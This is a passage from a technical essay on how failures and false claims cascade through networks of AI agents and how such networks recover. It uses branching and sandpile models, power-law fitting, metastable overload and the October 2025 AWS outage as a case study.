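When x is small, the right-hand side is about pkx for the single network, so a small working group can sustain itself if pk is above 1. For two networks it is about pk²x², which is much smaller than x when x is small, so a small working group always breaks up. Buldyrev and colleagues found that pk must be above 2.4554 for any large group to survive.

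With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected group until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but two interdependent networks collapse after a loss of 39%. This collapse is sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working just before that point and almost none just beyond it. Near the critical point, losses can slow for many rounds before the final collapse, so a pause in new failures doesn't prove the cascade is over.

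### Why unequal degrees become a weakness

When some nodes have many more links than others, a single network withstands random failures better, but a pair of interdependent networks becomes more fragile. Buldyrev and colleagues compared interdependent networks that all averaged four links per node and found that those with more unequal numbers of links collapsed after smaller random losses. In another example, a pair of scale-free networks averaging about 3.6 links per node collapsed after a random loss of about 25% of nodes, while a pair of random graphs with the same average would withstand a loss of about 31%.

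Their first reason is that partners are matched at random, so a hub in one network often depends on a node with few links in the other. That node can easily lose its connection, and the hub then fails too. Their second reason is that, for the same average degree, a network with hubs must also have more nodes with few links, and these are the first to drop out.

An agent network could have the same weakness if, for example, a coordinator linked to 60 workers relied on a login service with a single connection. But the first reason depends on agents being matched with tools at random. It would matter much less if the best-connected agents relied on the best-connected tools.

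### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The rule that a failed node's work moves to others fits agents well when a dispatcher reassigns tasks automatically or when requests switch to a backup model. It doesn't fit a team that drops a failed agent's tasks. Irsoy and colleagues also assume that the total load stays constant, which fits badly once agents retry requests or restart tasks. Requests also vary greatly in how many tokens they use. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that one coding session can use between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, so tokens per minute is often a better measure of load than the number of requests.

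Motter and Lai's traffic pattern is harder to justify. Agents in a team don't all send each other equal amounts, and the network usually doesn't automatically reroute messages around a failed coordinator. Shortest paths are a simplification even for power grids, where current divides among all the available lines. The version for the North American grid counts only paths from generators to local substations, which is closer to an agent network in which many agents send requests to a few services.

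Setting capacity in proportion to normal load assumes that engineers avoid paying for equipment they don't need. A provider may instead give every customer the same rate limit, regardless of use. Crucitti and colleagues report the same results when all nodes have equal capacity, set in proportion to the highest load in the network. Their finding doesn't cover a uniform limit below what the busiest agent needs, because that agent would be overloaded before anything failed.

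Of these assumptions, mutual dependence holds least often in agent networks. Agents usually need their tools, but most databases and search services keep running without the agents. When dependence runs only one way, a tool failure can stop agents, but the damage doesn't return to the tools and grow with each round. The one-to-one matching is also unrealistic, because many agents often share one tool and would all stop if it failed. An agent cut off from the largest group may still be able to finish its task, or switch to a second tool that does the same job.

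The model becomes more relevant as people put agents in charge of the systems those agents run on. If an agent is responsible for restarting servers when they fail and runs on one of those servers, the agent and that server depend on each other.

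## How large cascades get and how often

Two networks can have the same average cascade size but very different risks of a large cascade. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 agents. In the first, every seed brings down 10 agents, counting itself. In the second, 99% of seeds bring down only themselves and 1% bring down 901 agents, counting the seed, so the average is also 10. A team that can restart 50 agents at a time could handle every failure in the first network, but about one failure in a hundred would overwhelm it in the second.

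### A branching process

A branching process is the simplest model of how cascade sizes vary. One agent fails and causes a random number of further failures, and each does the same, independently of the others. Let m be the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. The R of the four-state model and Watts's B are averages of this kind. Francis Galton posed the branching-process problem in the nineteenth century to study why prominent families died out (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012, *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*).

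Each generation of failures is on average m times as large as the one before. If m is below 1, the average cascade size, including the seed, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

To find how often large cascades occur, we also need to know how the number of further failures varies. If each failed agent has many neighbours and a small chance of bringing down each one, this number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) gives the resulting probability of a cascade of size s:

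P(s) = (ms)^(s−1) e^(−ms) / s!

For large s, this probability is roughly proportional to s^(−3/2) e^(−s/c), where c = 1/(m − 1 − ln m). (The paper prints the approximation with the wrong sign in the exponent.) The probability falls slowly, as a power law, when s is well below the cutoff c, and exponentially when s is above it. The table assumes that the network never runs out of agents.

| m | Average size | Cutoff | Size 1 or 2 | At least 100 agents | At least 1,000 agents |
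|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 56% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | 51% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | none | 50% | 8.0% | 2.5% |

In all three cases, at least half the cascades stop at the seed or after one more failure, so typical cascades look much the same. When m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade size grows tenfold, but a cascade of at least 1,000 agents becomes more than a thousand times as likely.

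At m = 1 the cutoff disappears and the sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2, which we can derive by counting. In a cascade of s agents, every agent except the seed failed because of another agent, so the numbers of failures that the agents caused must add up to s − 1. Each number averages 1, so the sum is usually within about √s of s, and it equals s − 1 with a probability of roughly 1/√s. The numbers must also come in an order that doesn't end the cascade before it reaches s agents. Exactly one of the s rotations of any sequence with this sum meets that condition, which adds a factor of 1/s. Multiplying the two factors gives s^(−3/2).

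At m = 1, every cascade still ends, but the average size is infinite. The recorded average therefore never settles on a fixed value. With ten times as many cascades on record, the largest is typically about 100 times as large and the average about ten times as large.

### The same average with hubs

The exponent of 3/2 doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption. *Self-organized branching processes* gives a formula for the cutoff when each failure causes either two further failures or none. For m = 0.9, it gives 199, close to the 187 in the table. According to *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades* (2013), the probabilities of very large cascades depend only on the mean m and variance v of the number of further failures each failure causes. When m is near 1, the cutoff is about 2v/(1 − m)².

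Hubs can raise this variance without changing m. Suppose 1% of failures hit a hub that brings down 90 other agents, and the remaining 99% cause no further failures. Then m is still 0.9 and the average cascade size is still 10. But the cutoff rises from 187 to about 16,600, and the chance of a cascade of at least 1,000 agents rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 600.

### Hubs as reservoirs

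In that example, a hub fails as easily as any other agent. If hubs can hold more load than other agents, they can also stop cascades. Researchers have studied this with sandpile models, in which load builds up slowly and then moves on all at once.

In *Sandpile on scale-free networks* (2003), Goh, Lee and colleagues gave each node a holding capacity equal to its number of links. At each step, one grain lands on a random node. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples, sending one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Each moving grain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disappearing, which keeps the network from filling up. For AI agents, a grain could be a task, and an agent would topple by handing its entire backlog to its neighbours, then resume work.

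A node with k links topples once for every k grains it receives, so a hub with 200 links can absorb 199 grains first. As in the calculation of Watts's B, a moving grain reaches a node with k links with probability kpₖ/⟨k⟩, where pₖ is the share of such nodes and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. If all fill levels are equally likely, that node is one grain short of toppling with probability 1/k. The probability that the grain topples a node with k links, setting k more grains moving, is therefore pₖ/⟨k⟩. On average, each moving grain sets one more in motion, so m is 1 for any degree distribution and the model reaches its critical point without tuning.

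Suppose the share of nodes with k links falls as k^(−γ), where γ is the degree exponent. If γ is above 3, the variance is finite and the cascade exponent is 3/2. If γ is between 2 and 3, the variance is infinite, and the sum in the counting argument varies by about s^(1/(γ−1)) instead of √s. It is then less likely to equal exactly s − 1, so the cascade exponent, τ, becomes

τ = 1 + 1/(γ − 1) = γ/(γ − 1)

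The formula gives 3/2 at γ = 3, where the two cases meet, and its value approaches 2 as γ approaches 2. Goh and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on networks of a million nodes averaging four links each.

| Degree exponent γ | τ from the formula | τ in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None (Erdős–Rényi graph) | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| 2.8 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| 2.6 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
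| 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 2.2 | 1.83 | 1.95 |

The simulated exponents rise as predicted, but all are somewhat higher than the formula's values. Goh and colleagues attribute the gap to the finite size of the networks. At γ = 3 the formula also leaves out a logarithmic correction.

A higher exponent τ makes large cascades rarer. With τ = 3/2, cascades of at least 10,000 nodes are a tenth as common as cascades of at least 100. With γ = 2.5, τ is 5/3 and the ratio falls to about a twentieth. Goh and colleagues conclude that hubs make the network more resilient by acting as reservoirs.

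Their simulations support this less strongly than the table suggests, because the results include only cascades in which no grain disappeared. When a hub with 10,000 links topples, at least one grain disappears 63% of the time, so the results leave out many of the cascades in which the biggest hubs toppled. But *Sandpile Models on complex networks* (Fiagbe, de Kemmeter and Carletti, 2026) also reports lower exponents at higher γ, in networks of 10,000 nodes.

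Reservoirs also don't reduce the average amount of load that moves. Over time, as many grains of load must disappear as arrive. If a grain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disappearing each time it moves, each new grain must lead to 10,000 moves on average, whatever the network's structure.

Hubs can make the very largest cascades larger if m is slightly below 1. *Power Law Distributions of Offspring and Generation Numbers in Branching Models* studies infinite-variance branching in earthquakes. When its result is translated to degree exponents, the first power law continues up to a size of roughly 1/(1 − m)^((γ−1)/(γ−2)). Beyond that size, the probabilities follow a steeper power law instead of falling exponentially. For γ = 2.5 and m = 0.99, the change comes at around a million, compared with about 20,000 for the cutoff in the Poisson case. A network of 1,000 agents is far too small for a cascade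 to reach either size.

### How much capacity a hub needs

Hubs no longer affect the exponent when they have no more capacity than other nodes. In a second version of the model, Goh and colleagues gave every node with more than one link a capacity of two. A toppling node sent its two grains to two random neighbours. The exponent was about 1.5 for every network they tested.

In this version, a hub can no longer store much load or affect more than two neighbours at a time. Because both limits change together, the results don't show what would happen with a coordinator that has little capacity but affects 60 workers when it fails.

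Lee, Goh and colleagues (2004), in *Sandpile avalanche dynamics on scale-free networks*, examined cases in between, with capacity growing as k^(1−η) for η between 0 and 1. For γ between 2 and 3 − η, they found

τ = (γ − 2η)/(γ − 1 − η)

With η = 0, this is the earlier formula. If γ is 2.5, the exponent falls from 1.67 at η = 0 to 1.60 at η = 0.25 and 1.50 at η = 0.5. For hubs to raise the exponent in such a network, capacity must grow faster than the square root of the number of links. A hub with 100 times as many links as a worker would need more than ten times the worker's capacity. The paper's conclusion describes the exponent as increasing with γ, but in its formula the exponent decreases as γ increases.

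The 2003 result holds even when a node's capacity doesn't exactly match its number of links. Goh and colleagues got the same exponent when they multiplied each node's capacity by a random number between 0 and 1. They also got it when new grains landed more often on well-connected nodes.

However, a second way to fail weakens the protection. In *Sandpiles on Multiplex Networks*, Lee, Goh and Kim (2011) simulated nodes with links and capacities in two separate layers. A node that reached its limit in either layer toppled in both. Hubs toppled more often than when all the links formed a single layer, although the cascade exponent stayed the same. An agent with separate limits on requests and tokens could have this weakness, because spare capacity under one limit doesn't help when the agent reaches the other.

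### Lost work and triangles

If agents drop some of the work they pass on, m falls below 1. Fiagbe and colleagues show that m is 1 − f when a fraction f of moving grains disappears. Dropping a tenth of all reassigned tasks would therefore lower m from 1 to 0.9.

In Erdős–Rényi graphs and in random networks where all nodes have the same degree, the disappearance of moving grains produces an exponential cutoff in the distribution of cascade sizes. In scale-free networks, Fiagbe and colleagues' theory predicts that the power law remains but becomes steeper, with exponent γ instead of γ/(γ − 1). In their networks of 10,000 nodes, the steeper power law was clearly visible only when at least 40% of moving grains disappeared. When half disappeared, the fitted exponent was 2.08 for γ = 2.1 and 3.21 for γ = 3.

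Triangles had the opposite effect. When Fiagbe and colleagues added them to scale-free networks with γ = 3, the cascade exponent fell from 1.64 to 1.36. If the power laws held exactly, the share of cascades of at least 10 nodes that reached 1,000 would rise from 5% to 19%. Since *MoltGraph* reported high clustering on Moltbook, formulas that ignore triangles may underestimate how often large cascades occur in similar networks.

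But a ring and a square grid, which have many short loops, showed no clear power law in the same study. Trees didn't either, even though their lack of loops might seem to suit a branching process. Fiagbe and colleagues suggest that with so few links, grains soon return to nodes already visited, and that the many nodes with a single link end cascades early. For a chain or a star of agents, simulating the actual network would be safer than using a power-law exponent.

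### Power laws and two-peaked distributions

A power law includes many medium-sized cascades, whereas Watts's threshold model produces few between its two peaks of tiny and global ones.

The distribution of cascade sizes affects how much we can learn from past failures. If it follows a power law, we can use the numbers of 50-agent and 100-agent cascades to help estimate how often 500 agents will fail. But a long record of small failures is little help in estimating the chance of a global one if the distribution has two peaks. Averages are also misleading near the point where global cascades become possible. In simulations by Baumann and Starnini, the average cascade size jumped as the number of initial sharers grew, and around that jump single runs either grew large or stayed small.

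Failures that spread through single contact also produce two peaks in cascade size when m is above 1, so two peaks don't prove that agents follow a threshold rule. Suppose agents are linked at random, failed agents stay failed, and the number of further failures each one causes is Poisson with mean m. With m = 1.5, about 58% of seeds start a large cascade, which reaches about 58% of the agents. The other cascades die out early. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) also found a second peak at large sizes when failures spread easily.

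The two rules differ most when large cascades are rare. In the single-contact example with m = 1.02, about 4% of seeds start a large cascade, and those cascades reach about 4% of the agents. Large cascades are also rare near the upper edge of Watts's window, but they reach nearly all agents.

### Large disruptions from single hubs and single jobs

Hubs can cause large disruptions even when cascades are short. In a 2012 study of economies, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that independent shocks to single industries may not average out if some industries supply much of the rest of the economy.

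Suppose 10,000 agents contribute equally to a total, and each one's output varies independently by 10% from day to day. The total then varies by only 0.1%, because most of the ups and downs cancel. If a fifth of the total instead depends on one agent, that agent's variation moves the total by 2%. Adding agents doesn't reduce that 2% as long as a fifth of the total still depends on the same one.

The demands on a network can also produce a power law alone. *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) models overload in networks where demand varies between places according to a power law. It proves that, under certain conditions, the damage follows a power law too. Large failures usually occurred because demand at one place was far above the rest. Extra capacity made large failures rarer by a constant factor, but generally didn't change the power law's exponent.

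If a few of the agents' jobs are vastly larger than the rest, overload could follow a power law even in a network without hubs. Limiting the size of each job would address this more directly than adding links between agents.

*Sandpile Economics* (2026) grouped contractions in different economic sectors into 5,253 episodes across 40 countries and found a power law with exponent 1.62. The paper treats this as direct evidence of avalanches, but it counts any set of contractions in the same country within two years as one episode. A shared cause, such as a recession that hit many sectors separately, would therefore count as one large cascade.

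### Estimating the tail

If the branching model fits and m is below 1, we can estimate m by counting failures. Suppose 500 seeds led to 5,000 failures in total, including the seeds. Other failures caused 4,500 of these, so m is about 4,500/5,000, or 0.9. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for m is about 0.87 to 0.93, and the cutoff could be from about 115 to 350. So even a fairly precise estimate of m can leave a lot of uncertainty about the largest cascades.

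To test for a power law, researchers usually follow a procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009.

1. Choose the smallest size, x_min, from which the power law should hold. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (2026) describes the usual criterion, which is to minimise the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law.
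2. Estimate the exponent from the n cascades of at least that size, using α ≈ 1 + n/∑ln(xᵢ/(x_min − ½)), where xᵢ are their sizes. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n.
3. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted law, fit each one in the same way and check how often the fit is worse than for the real data. If this rarely happens, reject the power law.
4. Compare the power law with alternatives such as a log-normal or an exponential distribution.

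An exponent of 1.5 estimated from 100 cascades above x_min has a standard error of 0.05. That is just small enough to distinguish 1.5 from the 1.67 that the sandpile formula gives for γ = 2.5.

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) applied this approach to 1.5 million events from teams of 8 to 512 language-model agents. They measured a cascade's size by how much further work a claim set off, such as delegated tasks, revisions and objections. The sizes fitted a power law with a cutoff better than a log-normal distribution or a pure power law, and the exponents were between 2 and 3. These cascades were normal teamwork, so they don't show how often failures spread. Events from the same run also influence each other, which can make statistical tests look more conclusive than they are.

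A good fit to a power law doesn't show where the power law ends. For m = 0.99, *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019) found the branching distribution indistinguishable from a power law over the observed range. In a network of 1,000 agents, the cutoff of 19,900 would not be visible because the network would run out of agents first. Simulating networks of several sizes can help identify why the power law breaks down. If the break occurs at larger cascade sizes as the number of agents grows, network size is the cause. If it stays at the same cascade size, it probably reflects how the failures spread.

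The choice of fitting range also affects the estimated exponent. Fiagbe and colleagues set the upper limit by hand, at the largest cascade size before the data clearly departed from a power law. When very few grains disappeared, they also saw a small excess of cascades near the top of the range, which they attribute mainly to the finite size of the networks. Including this excess in the fit would make the exponent look lower.

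If the distribution has two peaks, it's better to estimate the probability of a global cascade by counting the runs that contain one. A count of zero doesn't mean the probability is zero. If each run has probability p of a global cascade, 1,000 independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A probability of about 0.3% is therefore still compatible with no global cascade in 1,000 runs. At that probability, a network with 100 seed failures a day would have a global cascade about every three days. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a global cascade.

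This limit applies only to the kinds of seed and the conditions tested in the runs. If each run starts with one random agent failing, the limit does not cover two agents failing together. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, studied joint failures in a model of Ecuador's supply chains with roughly 100,000 firms. After setting aside the 95 firms whose individual failure would cut output by more than 10%, they simulated the failure of two million random pairs and found none that strongly disrupted the whole network.

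They then failed sets of 100 or 500 firms at once and narrowed each damaging set down to the few firms responsible. They found 28 pairs that each destroyed more than 90% of output. In the most extreme pair, failing the firms separately destroyed a total of 0.36% of output, but failing them together destroyed 94%. Other firms could replace either supplier while the other still worked, but could not replace both at once. This amplification raised the average damage from pairs by only 0.71%.

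For agent networks, a similar search could start with pairs that back each other up, such as a main model and its substitute. It would show that a catastrophic combination exists, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how often both fail together.

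## How long recovery takes

A network's recovery time can mean three things: the time until failures stop spreading, until no agent is failing, or until the network works again at a stated level. *Recovery patterns and physics of the network* notes that network resilience has no single definition, and the choice of definition can change which of two networks looks better.

For example, we can compare a ring of 26 agents with a complete graph of 26. Suppose each failed agent brings down all its neighbours in the next round. Each agent works again three rounds after it failed and can't fail a second time. If the first failure happens in round 0, the durations are as follows:

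| | Ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last new failure | Round 13 | Round 1 |
| No agent failing | Round 16 | Round 4 |
| At least 75% of agents working again | Never below 75% | Round 4 |
| At least 80% of agents working again | Round 13 | Round 4 |

Each of the 26 agents loses three rounds of work in both the complete graph and the ring. In the complete graph, every agent is down by round 1. In the ring, only two more agents fail each round, so at most six are down at once and at least 77% keep working. A team that needs 75% of its agents would do better with the ring, while one that needs 80% would do better with the complete graph.

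Service can also take longer to recover than the agents do, because work piles up during the outage. Suppose a coordinator that receives 60 requests a second and can handle 75 is down for half an hour. When it returns, 108,000 requests are waiting, and it can clear only 15 of them a second on top of its normal work, so the backlog lasts another two hours. An outage of length T leaves a backlog that takes T/α to clear, where α is the spare capacity as a share of normal load. A hub with 10% spare capacity would need ten times the length of its outage to catch up, so hubs that run close to capacity slow recovery.

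### How quickly an error dies out

When failure passes by single contact, a false claim dies out if its growth factor per round, g = 1 − δ + βρ(A), is below 1. The expected number of agents holding it then shrinks in proportion to gᵗ after t rounds, which we can write as e^(−t|ln g|). It therefore falls to 1/e of its value, about 37%, in

1/|ln(1 − δ + βρ(A))|

rounds. This is the decay time. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, as in the earlier comparison, it is about 4.5 rounds in the ring of 26 and 19.5 in the star with 25 workers. A single agent with no links would have a decay time of 2.8 rounds. The complete graph has none, because the claim grows there.

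The hub slows recovery here because any of the 25 workers can persuade the coordinator again after it drops the claim, and the coordinator can then persuade the others.

The time to clear a claim depends on where it started, even though the decay time does not. In the star, an outbreak that starts at the coordinator soon has five times as many expected holders as one that starts at a worker, so it takes about 31 rounds (ln 5 decay times) longer to shrink to the same size. If all 26 agents hold the claim at the start, the expected number of holders falls below one by round 15 in the ring and by round 57 in the star. Both times are upper limits, because the linear equation overestimates the spread.

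Recovery gets much slower as a network approaches its critical point. The table shows how recovery time changes when we add workers to the star and keep everything else the same.

| Workers | ρ(A) | Growth factor | Decay time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.900 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.950 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.974 | 38 |
| 35 | 5.92 | 0.996 | 238 |

Close to the critical point, |ln g| is nearly equal to δ − βρ(A), so the decay time is about 1/(δ − βρ(A)). Halving the gap between βρ(A) and δ doubles the decay time, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. With 36 workers the gap is zero, and the linear equation gives no decay.

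The last rows exaggerate the delay in a real star network, because its true threshold is higher than the linear equation predicts. The slowdown could still serve as a warning, since a team that records how long small errors take to clear may see that time double while every outbreak is still small.

### Minutes or years

In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005) proved results about how long outbreaks last above and below the threshold. In their model, time is continuous and a corrected agent can adopt the claim again. Every outbreak in a finite network ends eventually, so they studied how the average time until no agent holds the claim depends on the number of agents, N.

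If β/δ is below 1/ρ(A), that average is at most

(ln N + 1)/(1 − (β/δ)ρ(A))

where one unit of time is the average time an agent takes to correct itself. (The paper's abstract prints the condition the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.) With β/δ = 1/6, the limit is 6.4 units for the ring of 26 and 25.5 for the star. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of N, a ring with a thousand times as many agents would still need at most 16.7.

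Their second theorem covers networks in which every group of up to M agents has at least η links per member to agents outside the group. If βη is above δ, new adoptions outpace corrections whenever M or fewer agents hold the claim. The outbreak can then end only through a long run of lucky corrections. Such runs become exponentially rarer as M grows, so the average survival time grows exponentially with some power of N.

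In the complete graph of 26 agents with the same β/δ, adoptions outpace corrections until 20 agents hold the claim. An exact calculation gives an average survival time of about 11 million time units. If an agent takes a minute on average to correct itself, that is 21 years, compared with at most six and a half minutes in the ring. In a complete graph of 13 agents, it would be a quarter of an hour.

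Average duration is especially misleading in a large star. Ganesh and colleagues found conditions under which nearly every outbreak that starts with a few workers dies out quickly, yet the average duration is exponentially long because the rare outbreaks that reach the coordinator last so long. Under the same conditions, if the coordinator holds the claim at the start, at least about a third of outbreaks become long-lived.

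Hubs have a similar effect in larger networks. For power-law networks with an exponent above 2.5, Ganesh and colleagues proved that an epidemic survives for a long time using only the star formed by the biggest hub and its neighbours. For exponents between 2 and 2.5, they used a densely linked core of well-connected nodes.

These results depend on agents being able to adopt the claim again after being corrected. If corrections are permanent, each agent needs at most one, and at least one agent is awaiting correction at any time during the outbreak, so the average duration can't exceed N units. In the complete graph of 26 agents, storing corrections permanently would cut the average from 11 million units to at most 26.

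### When removing the cause isn't enough

Overload can continue after the fault that started it is gone. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. Its callers wait ten seconds for an answer and make up to three attempts. A fault stops the service for a minute, and requests pile up. By the time engineers fix the fault, the queue is so long that every answer arrives after the caller has stopped waiting. Callers therefore make all three attempts, and the service receives 180 requests a second. The queue keeps growing even though the fault is fixed and callers still make only 60 new calls a second.

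Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021, and Huang and colleagues collected cases from real systems in 2022. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. Here the one-minute fault is the trigger, and the retries are the feedback loop.

Operators have to break the loop. If callers keep retrying, operators must cut demand below 33 requests a second so that three attempts per call fit within the capacity of 100. Until then, the service can't recover even at the 60 requests a second it handled before the fault. If callers stop retrying, arrivals fall to 60 a second and the queue shrinks by 40 a second without any cut in demand. Emptying the queue can also help, because new requests then get answers before their callers give up.

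A service that normally receives fewer than 33 requests a second would recover from the same fault unaided. Between 33 and 100, it works normally but is vulnerable, and ordinary monitoring might not reveal this because the retries haven't started. Hubs make the problem worse when many agents share a queue, because a delay for one caller then holds up all of them.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

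Most of the disruption from an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, came after engineers had fixed the first fault. The outage began in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 PM the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on, failed first. According to InfoQ (2025), the cause was a hidden defect in the automated system that manages the database's DNS records, which programs use to look up its network address. New connections failed because programs could no longer find the database. Database error rates returned to normal at 2:40 AM, less than three hours after the failure began.

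But Amazon's system for starting virtual servers also depended on the database. Kanaries, a software company, explains that this system holds a temporary lease on each physical machine, and that leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system had so much work under way that little of it finished, a condition called congestive collapse.

The same thing could happen to 1,000 agents that reconnect to one coordinator after an outage. Suppose the coordinator can process five reconnections a second, and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. If it works on all 1,000 at once, each needs 200 seconds, so every attempt expires. If it accepts only 200 at a time, each group takes 40 seconds, and all the agents are back after 200 seconds.

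Amazon's recovery time depends on what we count as recovery. The table lists the time from the first failure to each end point. The time for server launches comes from a summary by meetpateltech, in *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*, and the last row comes from Converge Digest, a trade publication.

| End point | Time since first failure |
|---|---|
| Increased database errors end | 2 hours 52 minutes |
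| Failures of new server launches end | 10 hours 48 minutes |
| AWS's official end of the event | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| All services back to normal operation, some still with backlogs | 15 hours 13 minutes |

About four-fifths of the official outage came after the database had recovered. Not all of that time fits the definition of a metastable failure. The load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, had separate connection errors that began almost three hours after the database recovered. Amazon also deliberately slowed recovery by limiting server launches, and relaxed the limits gradually through the afternoon, as Converge Digest describes.

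The outage involved two kinds of failure. Other services first failed because they lost the support of a hub, and one of them then failed from overload as it tried to rebuild what it had lost. A model of only the first kind would have predicted recovery at about 2:40 AM.

### False claims that outlast a correction

An error can also remain in a network of agents after someone has corrected its source. In the sales example, replacing the outdated notice doesn't change the 25 pieces of code that the workers have already written, or any notes they have saved.

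Suppose every agent reads a file each round that contains the wrong server address, and the agents exchange no messages. In each round, an agent that doesn't hold the wrong address accepts it with probability β = 0.05, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ = 0.3. The share of agents holding the wrong address, s, stops changing when δs = β(1 − s), which gives s = β/(β + δ). This is 14%, or about four of 26 agents, and the share stays there for as long as the file is wrong.

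In the model, the file is a hub that never corrects itself, so if someone restarts every agent but leaves the file alone, more than half of that 14% is back after two rounds. Correcting the file without restarting any agents works better, because the share then falls by 30% each round.

Hubs can speed recovery when they carry the correction. A correction in the shared file is available to all 26 agents in the next round, whereas one passed from neighbour to neighbour around a ring takes 13 rounds to reach the last agent. The agents still have to accept the correction, and they may have good reason to doubt it if much of their saved work contradicts it.

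Xie and colleagues call this resistance "consensus inertia". Later steps build on earlier ones, so a late correction conflicts with a chain of consistent work. They intervened at three steps and counted the "polluted rounds", their measure of how much work containing the error had built up beforehand.

| Step of the intervention | Agent corrected | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
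| 4 | QA engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The table shows that a later correction has more to undo. It doesn't show how long recovery took, because the count stops at the intervention. Some increase was inevitable, since an error corrected later has more time to enter the work. The count rose by 1.9 between steps 2 and 4 and by 1.0 between steps 4 and 6, so there is no sign that the damage accelerated. The middle intervention also targeted a different role, which makes the three cases harder to compare.

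Xie and colleagues' near-zero estimates of δ are weak evidence that agents can't recover by themselves. The main estimates come from teams of five agents over five rounds, and the "error" was a random code word that no agent had a reason to correct. Once every agent had repeated the code word, they recorded it as present in all later rounds, so a later recovery could not have appeared in the data.

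Their defence, which checks claims as they pass between agents, also seems to work by prevention. In two frameworks it greatly reduced the fitted β, meaning that agents adopted fewer false claims. The fitted δ fell to zero instead of rising, so there is no evidence that agents got rid of false claims faster.

### Networks with two stable states

A network can also get stuck if its agents need working neighbours, even without a queue or a false claim. Majdandzic and colleagues studied this in a 2014 model of spontaneous recovery. A node can fail for internal reasons and stay down for some time. It can also fail, with some probability, when too few of its neighbours are working, but it recovers sooner from this kind of failure.

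We can work through a version with ten neighbours per agent. Suppose internal problems keep each agent down 20% of the time. In any round after four or fewer of its neighbours were working, an agent that has no internal problem still fails with probability 80%. Let z be the share of agents that are down, and let F(z) be the probability that at most four of ten neighbours are working. If neighbours fail independently, the next round's share is

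0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × F(z)

This equation has two stable solutions. In one, about 20% of agents are down, nearly all because of internal problems. In the other, 83% are down, mostly because their neighbours are.

If internal problems become more common, the network stays mostly up until they affect about 31% of agents, and then it collapses. Reducing them to 20% doesn't restore it, even though the network stayed mostly up at that level before the collapse. They would have to fall below about 4.5% for the network to recover without further help.

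Restarting agents can help the network recover even if internal problems don't decrease, but only if enough agents restart together. With 83% of agents down, restarting 20% of all agents at once lowers the share that are down to 63%, but it then climbs back to 83%. Restarting 30% lowers it to 53%, and it keeps falling, reaching 21% after five more rounds. Restarting the same agents one at a time would fail because each would have too few working neighbours.

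A small network can recover by chance, without a mass restart. If enough agents happen to recover in the same round, the rest follow. Majdandzic and colleagues described this as spontaneous recovery. The network can also collapse by chance, without any new fault.

Whether hubs speed this recovery depends on how many working neighbours they need. In the bad state, 17% of agents are working. An agent with ten neighbours that needs five of them working has enough in about one round in 60. A hub with 100 neighbours that needs half of them working almost never has enough, so it is among the last to recover. If the hub also needs only five, it nearly always has enough, because about 17 of its neighbours are working, and it can return early and support the others.

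### Which agents to repair first

Repair often starts while failures are still spreading. *Dynamics and resiliency of networks with concurrent cascading failure and self-healing* models this with a self-healing mechanism that starts partway through the cascade. The order of repairs can then determine how large the cascade gets.

Suppose failure spreads around the ring of 26 as in the first example, but agents stay down until someone repairs them, and a repaired agent can't fail again. After round 2, five agents are down, and from then on a team repairs two agents at the start of each round. If it repairs the two agents at the edges of the failed group first, no more agents fail, and the last repair is in round 5. If it repairs agents in the order they failed, the failure keeps spreading until all 26 agents have failed, and the last repair is in round 15.

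When a failed coordinator has brought down every worker in a star, no working agents are left to protect, so repair order affects only how soon service returns. If the workers can't work without the coordinator, repairing it first lets each worker start as soon as it is repaired. If the coordinator is repaired last, no work gets done until all 26 repairs are complete, which takes 13 rounds at two repairs a round. A hub that other agents depend on should therefore usually be repaired first.

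Overload is an exception, because repairing a hub early then helps only if something limits the load it receives. Suppose all four coordinators from the earlier example are down, each with a capacity of 75 requests a second, and total demand is still 240 requests a second. The first one to return would receive all the requests and fail again. The team has to bring all four back at the same time or turn away everything above 75 requests a second for each running coordinator.

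### How long a repair can wait

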